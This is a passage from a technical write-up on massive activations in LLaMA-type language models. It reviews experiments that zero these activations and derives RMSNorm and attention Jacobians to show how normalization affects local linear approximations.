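| LLaMA2-7B, perplexity on PG-19 | 8.57 | infinite | 8.59 |
| LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, perplexity on WikiText | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B, perplexity on C4 | 7.22 | 5,526 | 7.22 |
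| LLaMA2-13B, perplexity on PG-19 | 7.16 | 4,759 | 7.16 |
| LLaMA2-13B, accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

At most four values change in the smaller model and two in the larger. Three of the benchmarks offer two answers per question and two offer four, so guessing would score about 40% on average. Both models therefore do no better than guessing once these values are set to zero. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero had no effect.

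The infinite perplexities probably come from numerical overflow, so their exact size means little. When Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-7B with a start-of-text marker in front of each input, the model still collapsed completely, with WikiText perplexity rising from 5.13 to 8,977.

Experiments of this kind are older than the term "massive activation". *BERT Busters* (2021) disabled single coordinates in the LayerNorm parameters of BERT-type models. Disabling 24 parameters, a scale and a bias in each of 12 layers, raised RoBERTa's loss almost fourfold, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen parameters did almost nothing. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) reported coordinates with values up to 3,000 in GPT-2, according to Sun and colleagues (2024). *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked such outlier dimensions to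 how often tokens occur in the training text. But disabling a LayerNorm coordinate affects every token in every layer, so it is a much broader intervention than overwriting four values once.

### How a value can be both constant and critical

A value that hardly depends on the text can still be very important. Its variation between texts shows only how much information it carries about them, but its importance depends on what later layers do with it. In the formula y = 2x + 1,000, the constant never changes, yet deleting it lowers every output by 1,000.

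Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that massive activations are constants of this sort and that attention uses them. In LLaMA2-7B, the spike tokens are attention sinks from layer 3 onwards. Other tokens receive nearly the same vector from them each time, which works like a fixed term added to the attention output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) supports this with a different intervention, which deletes what the feed-forward network adds to the start-of-text token of LLaMA3 8B in the layer where massive activations emerge. That token's vector then stays within about twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, and the attention sinks vanish at every depth.

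Most of the damage from removing a massive activation may therefore show up at other tokens. An experiment that records the layer's output only at the spike token could miss it.

### Removal is a very large displacement

The collapse shows that the model is sensitive to removing these coordinates. It doesn't show how the model responds to small changes in them, which is what a local linear model depends on, because zeroing them is a large change. The following figures are calculated from the means and standard deviations that Sun and colleagues (2024) report.

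| Value | Mean and standard deviation | Displacement when set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, largest | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | 18 standard deviations |
| LLaMA2-7B, second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | 18 standard deviations |
| LLaMA2-13B, largest | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 | over 87 standard deviations |
| LLaMA2-13B, second largest | −787.8 ± 8.0 | 98 standard deviations |
| LLaMA2-7B, median-sized | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0.7 standard deviations |

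The control rules out the idea that zeroing any four values is harmful. It doesn't show that massive coordinates are more sensitive than others per unit of change, because nobody moved an ordinary coordinate by a comparable amount. In the last row, zeroing a median-sized value moves it by 0.2, while zeroing the largest one moves it by 2,557.

A made-up function shows how much the two kinds of sensitivity can differ. Let g(t) = t/(t + 50), which rises quickly at first and then levels off, and let t start at 2,556.8. The slope there is 0.0000074, so moving t by one standard deviation changes g by about 0.001.

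| Share of t kept | True value of g | Prediction from the slope at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| 50% | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| 10% | 0.836 | 0.964 |
| 1% | 0.338 | 0.962 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.962 |

Setting t to zero eliminates the output, although g barely responds to small changes in t. The linear model is wrong by a factor of about 52 at zero, and almost all of the loss occurs in the last 10% of the path from 2,557 to zero. A different function could lose its output steadily or collapse after the first 5%, and the zeroing experiment would give the same result. The total effect of removal is the integral of the derivative along the whole path, so it barely constrains the derivative at the starting point.

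### Evidence on small changes

Sun and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing a small change when they set the values to their means. On a typical text, this moves the larger value by about one standard deviation, which is 5.5% of its size in LLaMA2-7B and 1.1% in LLaMA2-13B. Perplexity rises by at most 0.02, which is decent evidence that the models tolerate changes of the size that occur naturally.

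Replacing both massive values with their means gives weaker evidence about changes in one coordinate alone. The two values keep a nearly fixed ratio, so the replacement mostly scales them together. Normalization cancels most of such a change, but it would not cancel a change in the ratio. Perplexity is also a coarse measure here, because a layer's output could change noticeably without affecting the predicted words.

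The weights that read the residual stream point in the same direction. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, examined three Llama models and one Qwen model for what they call read-blindness. They score how weakly a weight matrix responds to a coordinate as

1/(1 + r)

where r is the matrix's squared response to that coordinate, divided by its average squared response over all coordinates. An ordinary coordinate scores 0.5. For the matrices that produce attention's value vectors, massive coordinates scored between 0.70 and 0.78, taking the highest score that each coordinate reached in any layer. Nearly every massive coordinate scored above nearly every other one. The matrices that produce the queries and those that feed the feed-forward network showed the same pattern, while the evidence for the keys was mixed.

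"Blindness" is a strong word for these numbers. Solving for r gives 0.28 to 0.43, so even in the layer that responds least, the matrix passes on a massive coordinate at 53% to 65% of the usual strength. In the running example, the larger massive value is about 55 after normalization and a typical bulk value is 0.02, so the massive value still dominates when its influence is halved. The finding makes an unusually large derivative along massive coordinates less likely, but that derivative also depends on factors other than the weights.

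In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured linearity more directly by counting how many of a network's neurons switch between their two regimes within a small neighbourhood of an input. A low count means the network is close to linear there. They then removed either the largest activations or the same number of random ones.

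| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by an attack | Boundaries nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT | Original | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| Small GPT | Top 4 set to zero | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Small GPT | Random 4 set to zero | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | Original | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | Top 6 set to zero | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 set to zero | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

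The attack is a small change to the input, chosen to do as much harm as possible. Without their largest activations, the models became more sensitive to the attack and less linear around their inputs. Massive activations may therefore make the rest of the network easier to approximate with a linear model, at least in these small models. A Jacobian computed after zeroing them therefore also describes a different function from the one the intact model computes.

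Fahradyan and colleagues prove a version of this effect, in which a large enough value in one coordinate pushes a state away from every boundary. The proof assumes that each neuron gives that coordinate enough weight, and it leaves out normalization. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found weak read weights, which makes the first assumption questionable for large language models, so the measurements are more convincing than the proof.

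### Collapse is not universal

The claim that removing massive activations destroys a model was at first based on tests of two models from one family. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 17 models that have massive activations. The table shows WikiText perplexity before and after setting these activations to zero, with a start-of-text marker included.

| Effect of zeroing | Models |
|---|---|
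| Collapse | LLaMA-2-7B (5.13 to 8,977), LLaMA-3.2-1B (9.07 to 6,249), LLaMA-3.2-3B (7.26 to 18,441), OLMo-7B (7.14 to 15,550), Mistral-7B (4.99 to 26 million), Gemma-7B (6.40 to about 10²⁴) |
| 10 to 25 times higher | Falcon-7B (10.89 to 109.65), Gemma-2-2B (8.05 to 101.73), Gemma-3-4B (6.88 to 172.25) |
| At most 12% higher | GPT-2 (30.42 to 30.57), Phi-2 (64.40 to 64.30), OPT-6.7B (10.99, unchanged), Falcon-2-11B (4.91 to 5.28), Gemma-2-9B (6.38 to 7.09), Gemma-3-1B (9.79 to 10.21), Gemma-3-12B (5.49 to 5.52), Phi-4 (6.08 to 6.23) |

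Zeroing the values was nearly harmless in eight of the 17 models. Model size is a poor predictor of the harm, since zeroing badly damaged the middle-sized of the three Gemma-3 models and hardly affected the other two. Setting the values to their means made little difference in any model, so the finding that they behave like constants generalizes much better than the finding that they are indispensable.

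Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models collapse. They noticed that the damage tends to be worse when the values rise abruptly, stay level and fall abruptly, but the pattern is weak and Gemma-7B is an exception.

Part of this pattern may come from the experiment's design. Owen and colleagues intervene only once, where the massive activations first appear. This removes nearly the whole value in LLaMA2-7B. In models such as Phi-2 and OPT, where the values build up gradually, it removes only what has accumulated by then, and later layers may add the rest. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* also notes that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B develop massive activations in more than one stage. Zeroing the coordinates after every layer that adds to them would show whether these models can work without them.

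### Tracing the values to particular weights

Removing the weights that create massive activations also badly damages the model. In a Llama-type feed-forward network, two matrices produce a long intermediate vector, and a third maps it back to the residual stream. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that massive activations begin as spikes in this intermediate vector, in one early layer. They zeroed the rows of the first two matrices that produce the five largest spikes and, separately, zeroed all the rows except those.

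| Model | Original accuracy | Five rows zeroed | Only five rows kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

In the smallest of these models, the five rows make up about 0.0005% of all parameters. Keeping only those rows lowers accuracy by two percentage points, so this part of the layer seems mostly to produce massive activations. Other model families are less fragile. Mixtral declined considerably but did not break down completely even with 50 rows zeroed, and the effect on Phi-3 depended on model size.

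Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced this to a single weight in the third matrix. Setting it to zero in Llama-7B cut average accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1%, while removing the 7,000 other largest weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In LLaMA2-7B, the corresponding weight feeds coordinate 2533, one of the two that Sun and colleagues (2024) found from the activations. The agreement between these two unrelated methods is a useful check on the procedure above.

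However, you can't find such weights by size alone. Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models using the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published. In five others, they removed the largest weights, which had no measurable effect.

Removing a weight is also a less precise test than overwriting an activation, because the weight acts on every token. Yu and colleagues found that removing the weight reduced the massive activation by 75%. When they restored the activation but left the weight at zero, the model regained only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the rest of the damage must come from the weight's other effects.

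### Intermediate values

Gradually scaling the massive activations would separate the two kinds of sensitivity. The closest experiment is also by Yu and colleagues, who multiplied the super weight by factors from 0 to 3 and measured benchmark accuracy. Since a factor of 0 leaves a quarter of the activation, and the third matrix is linear, a factor of 3 should raise the activation to about 2.5 times its normal value where it first appears. Accuracy improved very slightly at some factors above 1. This suggests that the model tolerates a larger activation, but the evidence is again limited because the weight also affects other tokens.

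Fahradyan and colleagues set the dominant activation of a small image classifier to 66% and 33% of its value, but they show pictures of the resulting boundaries rather than a loss curve. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* masks some coordinates with large normalization weights in the normalized attention input of Qwen3-4B. This makes the spike token's direction less fixed, and scores on five benchmarks rose slightly. The masked coordinates may not be the massive ones, so this is indirect evidence that a partial reduction can be harmless.

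None of these experiments measures how a layer's contribution changes as its massive activations shrink, but the measurement is simple. For a massive coordinate k with value xₖ, let x⁰ be the same state with that coordinate set to zero, let eₖ be the unit vector along it, and let η be a small fraction of its standard deviation. Then compare

average slope = ‖f(x) − f(x⁰)‖ / |xₖ|

local slope = ‖f(x + ηeₖ) − f(x)‖ / η

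Using the contribution f keeps the skip connection from adding the same trivial response to both slopes. If the layer is linear along this coordinate, the two slopes are equal. In the made-up example above, the average slope is 52 times the local one. When the ratio is large, the damage from removal can't be used to estimate the derivative. A ratio near 1 is less conclusive, because a curve can bend in between and still have the same average slope. It therefore helps to try a few intermediate values.

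The massive values normally move together, so the comparison should cover both scaling all of them by the same factor and changing one alone. The effect on later tokens should be measured separately, with those tokens' contributions in place of f(x), because attention uses the constants there.

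## Work out how normalization changes the response

A short formula gives the exact slope of the normalization step, while other slopes usually have to be measured by running the model. Attention and the feed-forward network receive the state only after normalization, so this slope also limits how the layer contribution can respond. Unless a source is named, the numbers below are calculated from the running example, in which a LLaMA2-7B spike token has values of 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 in two coordinates and about 1 in the other 4,094.

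### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

Let x be the state entering the normalization, d its number of coordinates, and γ the vector of learned scales (called g in the earlier formula for RMSNorm). The divisor is

ρ = √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

and the output is yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ/ρ. A change in xⱼ affects yⱼ directly. It also affects every output through ρ, which depends on all the coordinates. The derivative follows in four steps.

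1. Squaring the divisor gives ρ² = (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε. Differentiating both sides with respect to xⱼ gives 2ρ · ∂ρ/∂xⱼ = 2xⱼ/d, so ∂ρ/∂xⱼ = xⱼ/(dρ).
2. By the chain rule, the derivative of 1/ρ is −1/ρ² times that, or −xⱼ/(dρ³).
3. By the product rule, ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = γᵢ([i = j]/ρ − xᵢxⱼ/(dρ³)), where [i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same coordinate and 0 otherwise.
4. Collecting these entries into a matrix gives the Jacobian.

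J_N = diag(γ)/ρ · (I − xxᵀ/(dρ²))

diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix with entries γ, and xxᵀ is the matrix whose (i, j) entry is xᵢxⱼ. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proves the same formula.

A state with two coordinates, x = (1, 7), shows how it behaves. With both scales equal to 1 and ε = 0, ρ is 5 and the normalized state is (0.2, 1.4). The Jacobian then has these entries:

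| | Per unit of change in the small coordinate | Per unit of change in the large coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the small output | 0.196 | −0.028 |
| Effect on the large output | −0.028 | 0.004 |

Moving the large coordinate changes the small output seven times as much as it changes the large one. Computing the outputs directly confirms this. When the large coordinate goes from 7 to 8, the small output falls by 0.025 and the large one rises by 0.003.

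### What the formula implies for massive coordinates

If a perturbation δ is perpendicular to x, the second term in the bracket vanishes and the response is diag(γ)δ/ρ, so the gain falls as 1/ρ. In a spike token, x points almost entirely along the two massive coordinates, so a perturbation to a bulk coordinate is almost perpendicular to x. With ρ at 46.4 and a learned scale of 1, raising a bulk coordinate by 1 raises its normalized value by only 0.022. Without the massive values, ρ would be about 1, and the same change would raise the normalized value by almost 1.

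A perturbation along x is a different matter. The bracket multiplies it by

1 − ‖x‖²/(dρ²) = ε/ρ²

With ε = 10⁻⁵, the value Chen and colleagues use in the models they train, this is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the change almost completely disappears. *Chaos in reason* leaves out ε, which makes the cancellation exact and turns the bracket into a projection, a matrix that removes one direction and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged.

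This cancellation applies to most of the natural variation in massive activations, since the two values rise and fall together. Raising both by 5.5%, about one standard deviation, moves the normalized state, which has length 64, by 0.08. Raising only the larger one by 5.5% moves it by 1.5, about 20 times as far, even though the perturbation is slightly smaller. A test that perturbs one massive coordinate alone therefore moves the normalized state much farther than normal variation in their common scale does.

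Moving a massive coordinate also rescales every other coordinate. The size of this effect depends on the coordinate's share of the squared length:

sₖ = xₖ²/(dρ²)

For small changes, a 1% rise in xₖ lowers every other output by sₖ percent and raises output k by 1 − sₖ percent. The share sₖ is 0.74 for the larger massive coordinate, 0.26 for the smaller one, and about one ten-millionth for a bulk coordinate. The same formula applies to outlier dimensions at ordinary tokens. A coordinate of 20 among 4,095 coordinates of about 1 has a share of 0.09, so changing it rescales the other outputs noticeably, but much less than changing a massive coordinate does.

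None of this makes the derivative along a massive coordinate large. If the learned scales are all 1, a unit change in coordinate k moves the normalized state by a distance of

√(1 − sₖ)/ρ

which is 0.011 for the larger massive coordinate and 0.022 for a bulk coordinate. Per unit of change, then, the massive coordinate is about half as influential as an ordinary one at this step. Zeroing it does more damage because the change is far larger. Learned scales and later weights could still make the layer as a whole more sensitive to it.

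### The LayerNorm version

LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ before dividing by σ. Subtracting the mean is a linear map, I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the vector of ones. Applying the chain rule to this map and the RMSNorm formula, with c = x − μ1 for the centred state, gives

J_LN = diag(γ)/σ · (I − 11ᵀ/d − ccᵀ/(dσ²)), with σ² = ‖c‖²/d + ε

*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) derives this matrix and shows that it removes any change that adds the same number to every coordinate. A change along c shrinks by a factor of ε/σ², just as a change along x does under RMSNorm. Emadi also points out that LayerNorm treats each token separately, so making one token's state larger leaves the normalized states of the others unchanged. RMSNorm also treats each token separately, so with either normalization, a massive activation can affect other tokens within a layer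 only through attention.

In the running example the mean is only 0.26, so σ and ρ are almost equal and the effects above still apply. The main difference is that a massive coordinate now shifts the others as well as rescaling them. Setting the larger massive coordinate to zero changes the mean by 0.62, which shifts every centred bulk value by the same amount, and these values have a typical size of 1. A linear model captures this shift exactly because the mean is a linear function of the state, so the model's errors come from the divisor.

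### Scaling the massive values up and down

The Jacobian describes tiny changes, and the divisor makes it possible to check how far it can be trusted. Multiply both massive values by 1 + f and leave the bulk alone. The squares of the massive values add up to M = 8.81 million and those of the bulk to B = 4,094, so the new divisor is

ρ(f) = √(((1 + f)²M + B)/d)

Every normalized bulk value changes by the factor ρ/ρ(f). The linear model predicts a factor of 1 − sf, where s = 0.9995 is the combined share of the two massive coordinates.

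| f | New divisor | True magnification of the bulk | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 92.8 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| +0.5 | 69.6 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| −0.055 | 43.8 | 1.058 | 1.055 |
| −0.5 | 23.2 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| −0.9 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| −0.99 | 1.1 | 42 | 2.0 |
| −1 | 1.0 | 46 | 2.0 |

The linear model is very accurate for a change of one standard deviation, but it fails for larger changes. It predicts that removing the massive values doubles the bulk, when the bulk actually grows 46-fold. Doubling the massive values halves the bulk, but the linear model predicts that the bulk falls to zero.

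Suppose the massive values change by a fraction f. As long as they dominate the divisor, the true magnification is close to 1/(1 + f) and the linear prediction is close to 1 − f. These differ by f²/(1 + f), and the true change has magnitude |f|/(1 + f), so the error is about |f| times the true change. Changing the massive values by 5.5% therefore gives an error of about 5.5%, and halving them gives an error of about 50%.

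With an error tolerance of 10% of the true change, the validity radius for this kind of scaling is therefore a change of about 10%. That is nearly two standard deviations in LLaMA2-7B and about nine in LLaMA2-13B, where the standard deviation is 1.1%. So normalization alone should not prevent a linear model from covering most of the natural variation, though the attention and feed-forward steps could make the radius smaller.

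For removal, the same calculation sets both massive values to zero. This moves the normalized state by 89.5 over a displacement of 2,968, an average slope of 0.030. The local slope in the same direction is 0.00046, about 65 times smaller. Normalization alone produces this gap, before any attention or feed-forward computation.

If the learned scales are all 1, the normalized state has a length of 64 with or without the massive values, so the 46-fold magnification of the bulk doesn't give later steps enormous inputs. But zeroing the massive values turns the normalized state by 89 degrees, so the layer receives an input almost perpendicular to the one it normally gets at this token. This may be part of why zeroing these values makes perplexity much worse in some models.

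Zeroing only the larger value would have a much milder effect than zeroing both. The remaining value keeps the divisor at 23.6, so the bulk grows by a factor of only 1.97 (the linear prediction is 1.74) and the state turns by 59 degrees. If the damage in a real model comes mainly from magnifying the bulk, removing one massive value at a time should do far less harm than removing both. If it comes mainly from the change in direction, removing just the larger one could be very harmful.

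### Changes to the bulk look linear because they barely register

Now leave the massive values alone and perturb the bulk. If δ is perpendicular to x, then ‖x + δ‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖δ‖², and ignoring ε the divisor grows from ρ to

ρ√(1 + ‖δ‖²/‖x‖²)

The linear model keeps the divisor from before the perturbation, so its predicted output is too large by a factor of √(1 + ‖δ‖²/‖x‖²), which is about 1 + ‖δ‖²/(2‖x‖²) for small perturbations. A massive activation makes this error very small by increasing ‖x‖, but it also raises ρ, which shrinks the response.

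The table compares a perturbation of length 64, as long as the entire bulk, with and without the massive values. All learned scales are 1.

| | With massive values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Divisor ρ | 46.4 | 1.0 |
| Distance the normalized state moves | 1.4 | 49 |
| Length of the remainder | 0.015 | 26.5 |
| Remainder as a share of the true change | 1.1% | 54% |

By the score recommended earlier, normalization is nearly linear at the spike token and badly nonlinear without the massive values, even though both columns use the same function and perturbation. Scoring the bulk separately doesn't help. It lowers the error at the spike token to about 0.03%, because most of the remainder is in the massive coordinates.

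The effect carries over to the rest of the layer. Write A for the Jacobian of the attention step with respect to its normalized input, holding the other tokens fixed. The Jacobian of h + Attention(RMSNorm(h)) is then

I + A·J_N

and the feed-forward step has the same form. Suppose A makes no perturbation more than ten times longer. At the spike token, a unit perturbation then changes the attention output by at most 0.22, while the skip connection passes it on at full size. Attention and the feed-forward network also receive an input that has moved by only 2% of its length, so their own nonlinearity has little chance to show.

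A low error at a spike token may therefore only show that the perturbation barely moved the normalized state. Reporting the size of that movement alongside the error helps distinguish this case from a linear response. If the normalized state moved by 1.4 at the spike token and by 49 at an ordinary token, the two errors are weak evidence of which token has the more linear response.

### Changes between two real states

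A perpendicular perturbation makes the state longer, so the linear model overshoots. Moving from one real state to another of similar length has the opposite effect. If two states have equal length and are an angle θ apart, the Jacobian of RMSNorm at one of them underestimates the change, measured along its true direction, by a factor of

1/cos²(θ/2)

This ignores ε and the learned scales. The factor is 1.33 for states 60 degrees apart and 2 for states 90 degrees apart.

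Hernandez and colleagues measured this kind of underestimate for the averaged Jacobians they used to decode relations. They integrated the true derivative along the straight line between the states of two subjects, then compared the result with the averaged Jacobian's prediction. For the four relations they report, the true change averaged 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted change, depending on the relation. In GPT-J, multiplying the Jacobian by 2.25 raised the average share of correctly matched predictions from 43% to 59%.

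They attribute the underestimate to layer normalization, which is a reasonable explanation for its direction but makes its size harder to explain. A single normalization would produce a factor of 2.5 only if the states were more than 100 degrees apart, and the states of two athletes in similar prompts are probably much closer than that. Their map crosses many layers, so the effects of several normalizations could add up, but the attention and feed-forward steps may well cause part of the underestimate. A single correction factor can't distinguish between these causes.

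### The gain bound and the evidence from gradients

The bracket in J_N has only two distinct eigenvalues, 1 and ε/ρ², so it never makes a perturbation longer. Multiplying by diag(γ) can lengthen it by at most the largest learned scale in absolute value, written ‖γ‖∞. This gives the bound that Chen and colleagues prove:

‖J_N‖ ≤ ‖γ‖∞/ρ

where ‖J_N‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. Emadi proves the same bound for LayerNorm with σ in place of ρ, and also a version that holds for every state, ‖γ‖∞/√ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a largest scale of 1, the universal bound is 316, while the local bound at the spike token is 0.022. A bound that has to cover every possible state is therefore useless for predicting the response at this one.

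The gain can also be unusually high. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) computes RMSNorm Jacobians for a training method and has to cap the factor 1/ρ at some tokens. OLMo-2 also normalizes the output of its feed-forward network, and at the start-of-text token in certain layers, the vector entering that normalization has an unusually low root-mean-square value, so 1/ρ amplifies changes instead of shrinking them. Because the first token may not always be the least responsive, ρ should be measured separately at each normalization.

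Much of the evidence about the gain in real models comes from training gradients, the derivatives of the training loss with respect to the states. Backpropagation multiplies these gradients by the transpose of J_N. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so a large ρ weakens gradients just as it weakens perturbations.

Chen and colleagues compared the length of the gradient before and after it passed back through the normalization. The longer the state, the more the gradient shrank, both in models they trained and in pretrained ones such as Llama-3.1-8B. The formula already guarantees this shrinking for every gradient, so the measurement mainly shows that the worst-case bound is a good guide to typical gradients.

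McClendon and colleagues tested the 1/ρ rule by removing large coordinates one at a time and multiplying the length of the gradient by the root-mean-square value of the state. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. But removing the massive activation changed the root-mean-square value by only about 5%, so the product would have stayed nearly constant even if the gradient had not changed. The small change in the root-mean-square value does show that in their experiment, unlike in the running example, the massive coordinate was only one of several that kept the divisor large.

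Chen and colleagues also use the gain to explain why massive activations develop. An attention sink passes information to many later tokens, so it receives gradients from all of them. In the models they examined, the gradient at the first token's normalized attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. A large ρ weakens this gradient before it rejoins the residual stream, and they suggest that models learn massive activations for this reason.

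To test the idea, they trained models with a change called V-scale, which weakens the gradient that reaches the sink through attention's value vectors. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. Its massive activations became much smaller, but the attention sinks remained. V-scale also alters the model's forward pass, so they trained another version in which only the gradients changed. Massive activations shrank in that version too.

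This is good evidence that gradients help to produce massive activations, at least in Llama-type models of up to a billion parameters. Chen and colleagues don't rule out other causes, such as the optimizer. If they are right, the low gain at spike tokens is why the large values exist, and a linearity test at such a token measures the layer where training has made it unusually unresponsive.

### What happens without a shared divisor

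Massive coordinates can rescale the others only because normalization divides all coordinates by the same number. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that large values serve to do this rescaling. They replaced the normalization layers of a 2-billion-parameter model with dynamic tanh, which acts on each coordinate separately and therefore has a diagonal Jacobian. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, and the final training loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. The modified model trained stably only at a much lower learning rate, which may explain part of the increase in loss.

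Sun and colleagues (2026) made the same replacement in a 7-billion-parameter model and found no loss of quality. Perplexity went from 10.1 to 10.0, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether a model needs this rescaling, but in both, the very large values mostly disappeared once one coordinate could no longer affect the rest through a common divisor. This fits the view that massive activations matter largely through ρ.

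### Spike tokens look alike after normalization

Normalization also removes most of the differences between spike tokens. Sun and colleagues (2026) show that it turns them into bounded, sparse and nearly constant vectors. They are bounded because no normalized value can exceed √d (64 in LLaMA2-7B), and sparse because nearly all of their length is in a few coordinates. They are nearly constant because the ratio between the massive values is almost the same for every spike token. In LLaMA2-7B, spike tokens point in varied directions before the massive activations appear and in almost the same direction afterwards, with cosine similarities close to 1.

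In the running example, the two massive coordinates hold 99.95% of the squared length, so two spike tokens with the same massive values and unrelated bulks have a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Attention computes a key vector for each token and compares it with other tokens' queries to determine where those tokens attend. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens typically occupy only one or two dimensions per attention head.

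Nearly identical normalized states can still have very different Jacobians. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive values of the probable second spike token are about 31% as large as those of the first. If the two tokens had the same bulk, the second's divisor would be 14.6 and its normalized massive values would have magnitudes of about 55 and 33, almost the same as at the first token. But normalization would pass on a change in its bulk 3.2 times as strongly as at the first token. Averaging Jacobians over spike tokens because their normalized states match would therefore mix quite different gains.

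The sparsity result leaves out the learned scales, which Sun and colleagues absorb into the next weight matrix. This is harmless for their purposes, but the vector the model computes with the scales may not be sparse. Qiu and colleagues found that models often learn very small scales for outlier dimensions, in one case 0.006 where the average is about 1. With that scale, the massive coordinates in the running example would be 0.33 and −0.19, while the bulk would have length 1.4. The bulk would then dominate the vector, and the massive values would affect it almost entirely through the divisor.

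It is unclear how often this happens at massive coordinates. The small scales that Qiu and colleagues report are for outlier dimensions, which didn't overlap with massive coordinates in LLaMA2 but can in other models. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens. McClendon and colleagues found that the learned scale at the massive coordinate was similar to those at other large coordinates. The scales are stored with the model's weights, so you can easily check them before deciding which coordinates the layer uses.

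### Freezing the divisor

Holding ρ constant, as Golden's detached Jacobian does, reduces J_N to diag(γ)/ρ. This reproduces the output at x and gives the correct response to any perturbation perpendicular to x, including the low gain at spike tokens, but it omits the cancellation along x and the rescaling of other coordinates. If both massive values in the running example fall by 5.5%, the frozen version predicts that their normalized values also fall by 5.5%, but they actually fall by only 0.003%. The total movement it predicts is about 46 times too large and lies entirely in the massive coordinates, while nearly all of the true movement is in the bulk. Scaling the massive values together makes this difference obvious, but random perturbations would hardly reveal it, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has only 1/64 of its length along x, so the two versions differ by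 about 1.6%.

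## Choose the layer, tokens and context for the Jacobian

Normalization handles one token at a time, but attention mixes them. A layer takes in the states of all the tokens in a text and returns new states for all of them, so "the Jacobian of the layer" can mean three different matrices:

- Full Jacobian: how every token's output changes with every token's input.
- Last-token Jacobian: how the last token's output changes with its own input, while the earlier tokens are present but stay fixed.
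- Single-token Jacobian: how a token's output changes with its input when the layer processes that token alone.

For a text of 128 tokens in LLaMA2-7B, a layer's full Jacobian is a 524,288 × 524,288 matrix, which would take about 1.1 terabytes to store at four bytes per entry. Testing a linear model doesn't require storing it, because automatic differentiation can compute Jδ with about as much compute as a few runs of the layer. The choice of Jacobian should therefore depend on which tokens the perturbation changes, not on the size of the matrix.

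### How a change at a spike token reaches other tokens

Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, derive the exact Jacobian of an attention head between any two tokens. The formula is easiest to read when the text has only two. Let s be a spike token and t an ordinary token after it, with normalized states x_s and x_t. If t gives a share α of its attention to s and the rest to itself, its attention output is

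F_t = αWx_s + (1 − α)Wx_t

where W combines the head's value and output matrices. The share α depends on the scores x_tᵀBx_s and x_tᵀBx_t, where B combines the query and key matrices. Differentiating with respect to the spike token's state gives

∂F_t/∂x_s = αW + α(1 − α) W(x_s − x_t)(Bᵀx_t)ᵀ

The first term is the value path, by which the spike token passes on different content. The second is the key path, by which t changes how much attention it pays to s. The response of t to its own state is

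∂F_t/∂x_t = (1 − α)W + α(1 − α) W(x_s − x_t)(B(x_s − x_t) − Bᵀx_t)ᵀ

A last-token Jacobian contains only this second derivative. The spike token affects the Jacobian's values, since α and x_s appear in the formula, but the Jacobian has no entry for a change in the spike token.

Suppose each state is a single number, with x_s = 3, x_t = 1 and W = B = 1. Then α is 0.88, and the three Jacobians give these responses for the attention output at t:

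| Jacobian | Response to the spike token's state | Response to the token's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.09 | 0.33 |
| Last-token | left out | 0.33 |
| Single-token | left out | 1 |

Raising x_s from 3 to 3.1 raises the output by 0.109. The full Jacobian predicts this increase, but the last-token Jacobian predicts no change. The single-token Jacobian is also wrong by a factor of three about how the token's output responds to its own input.

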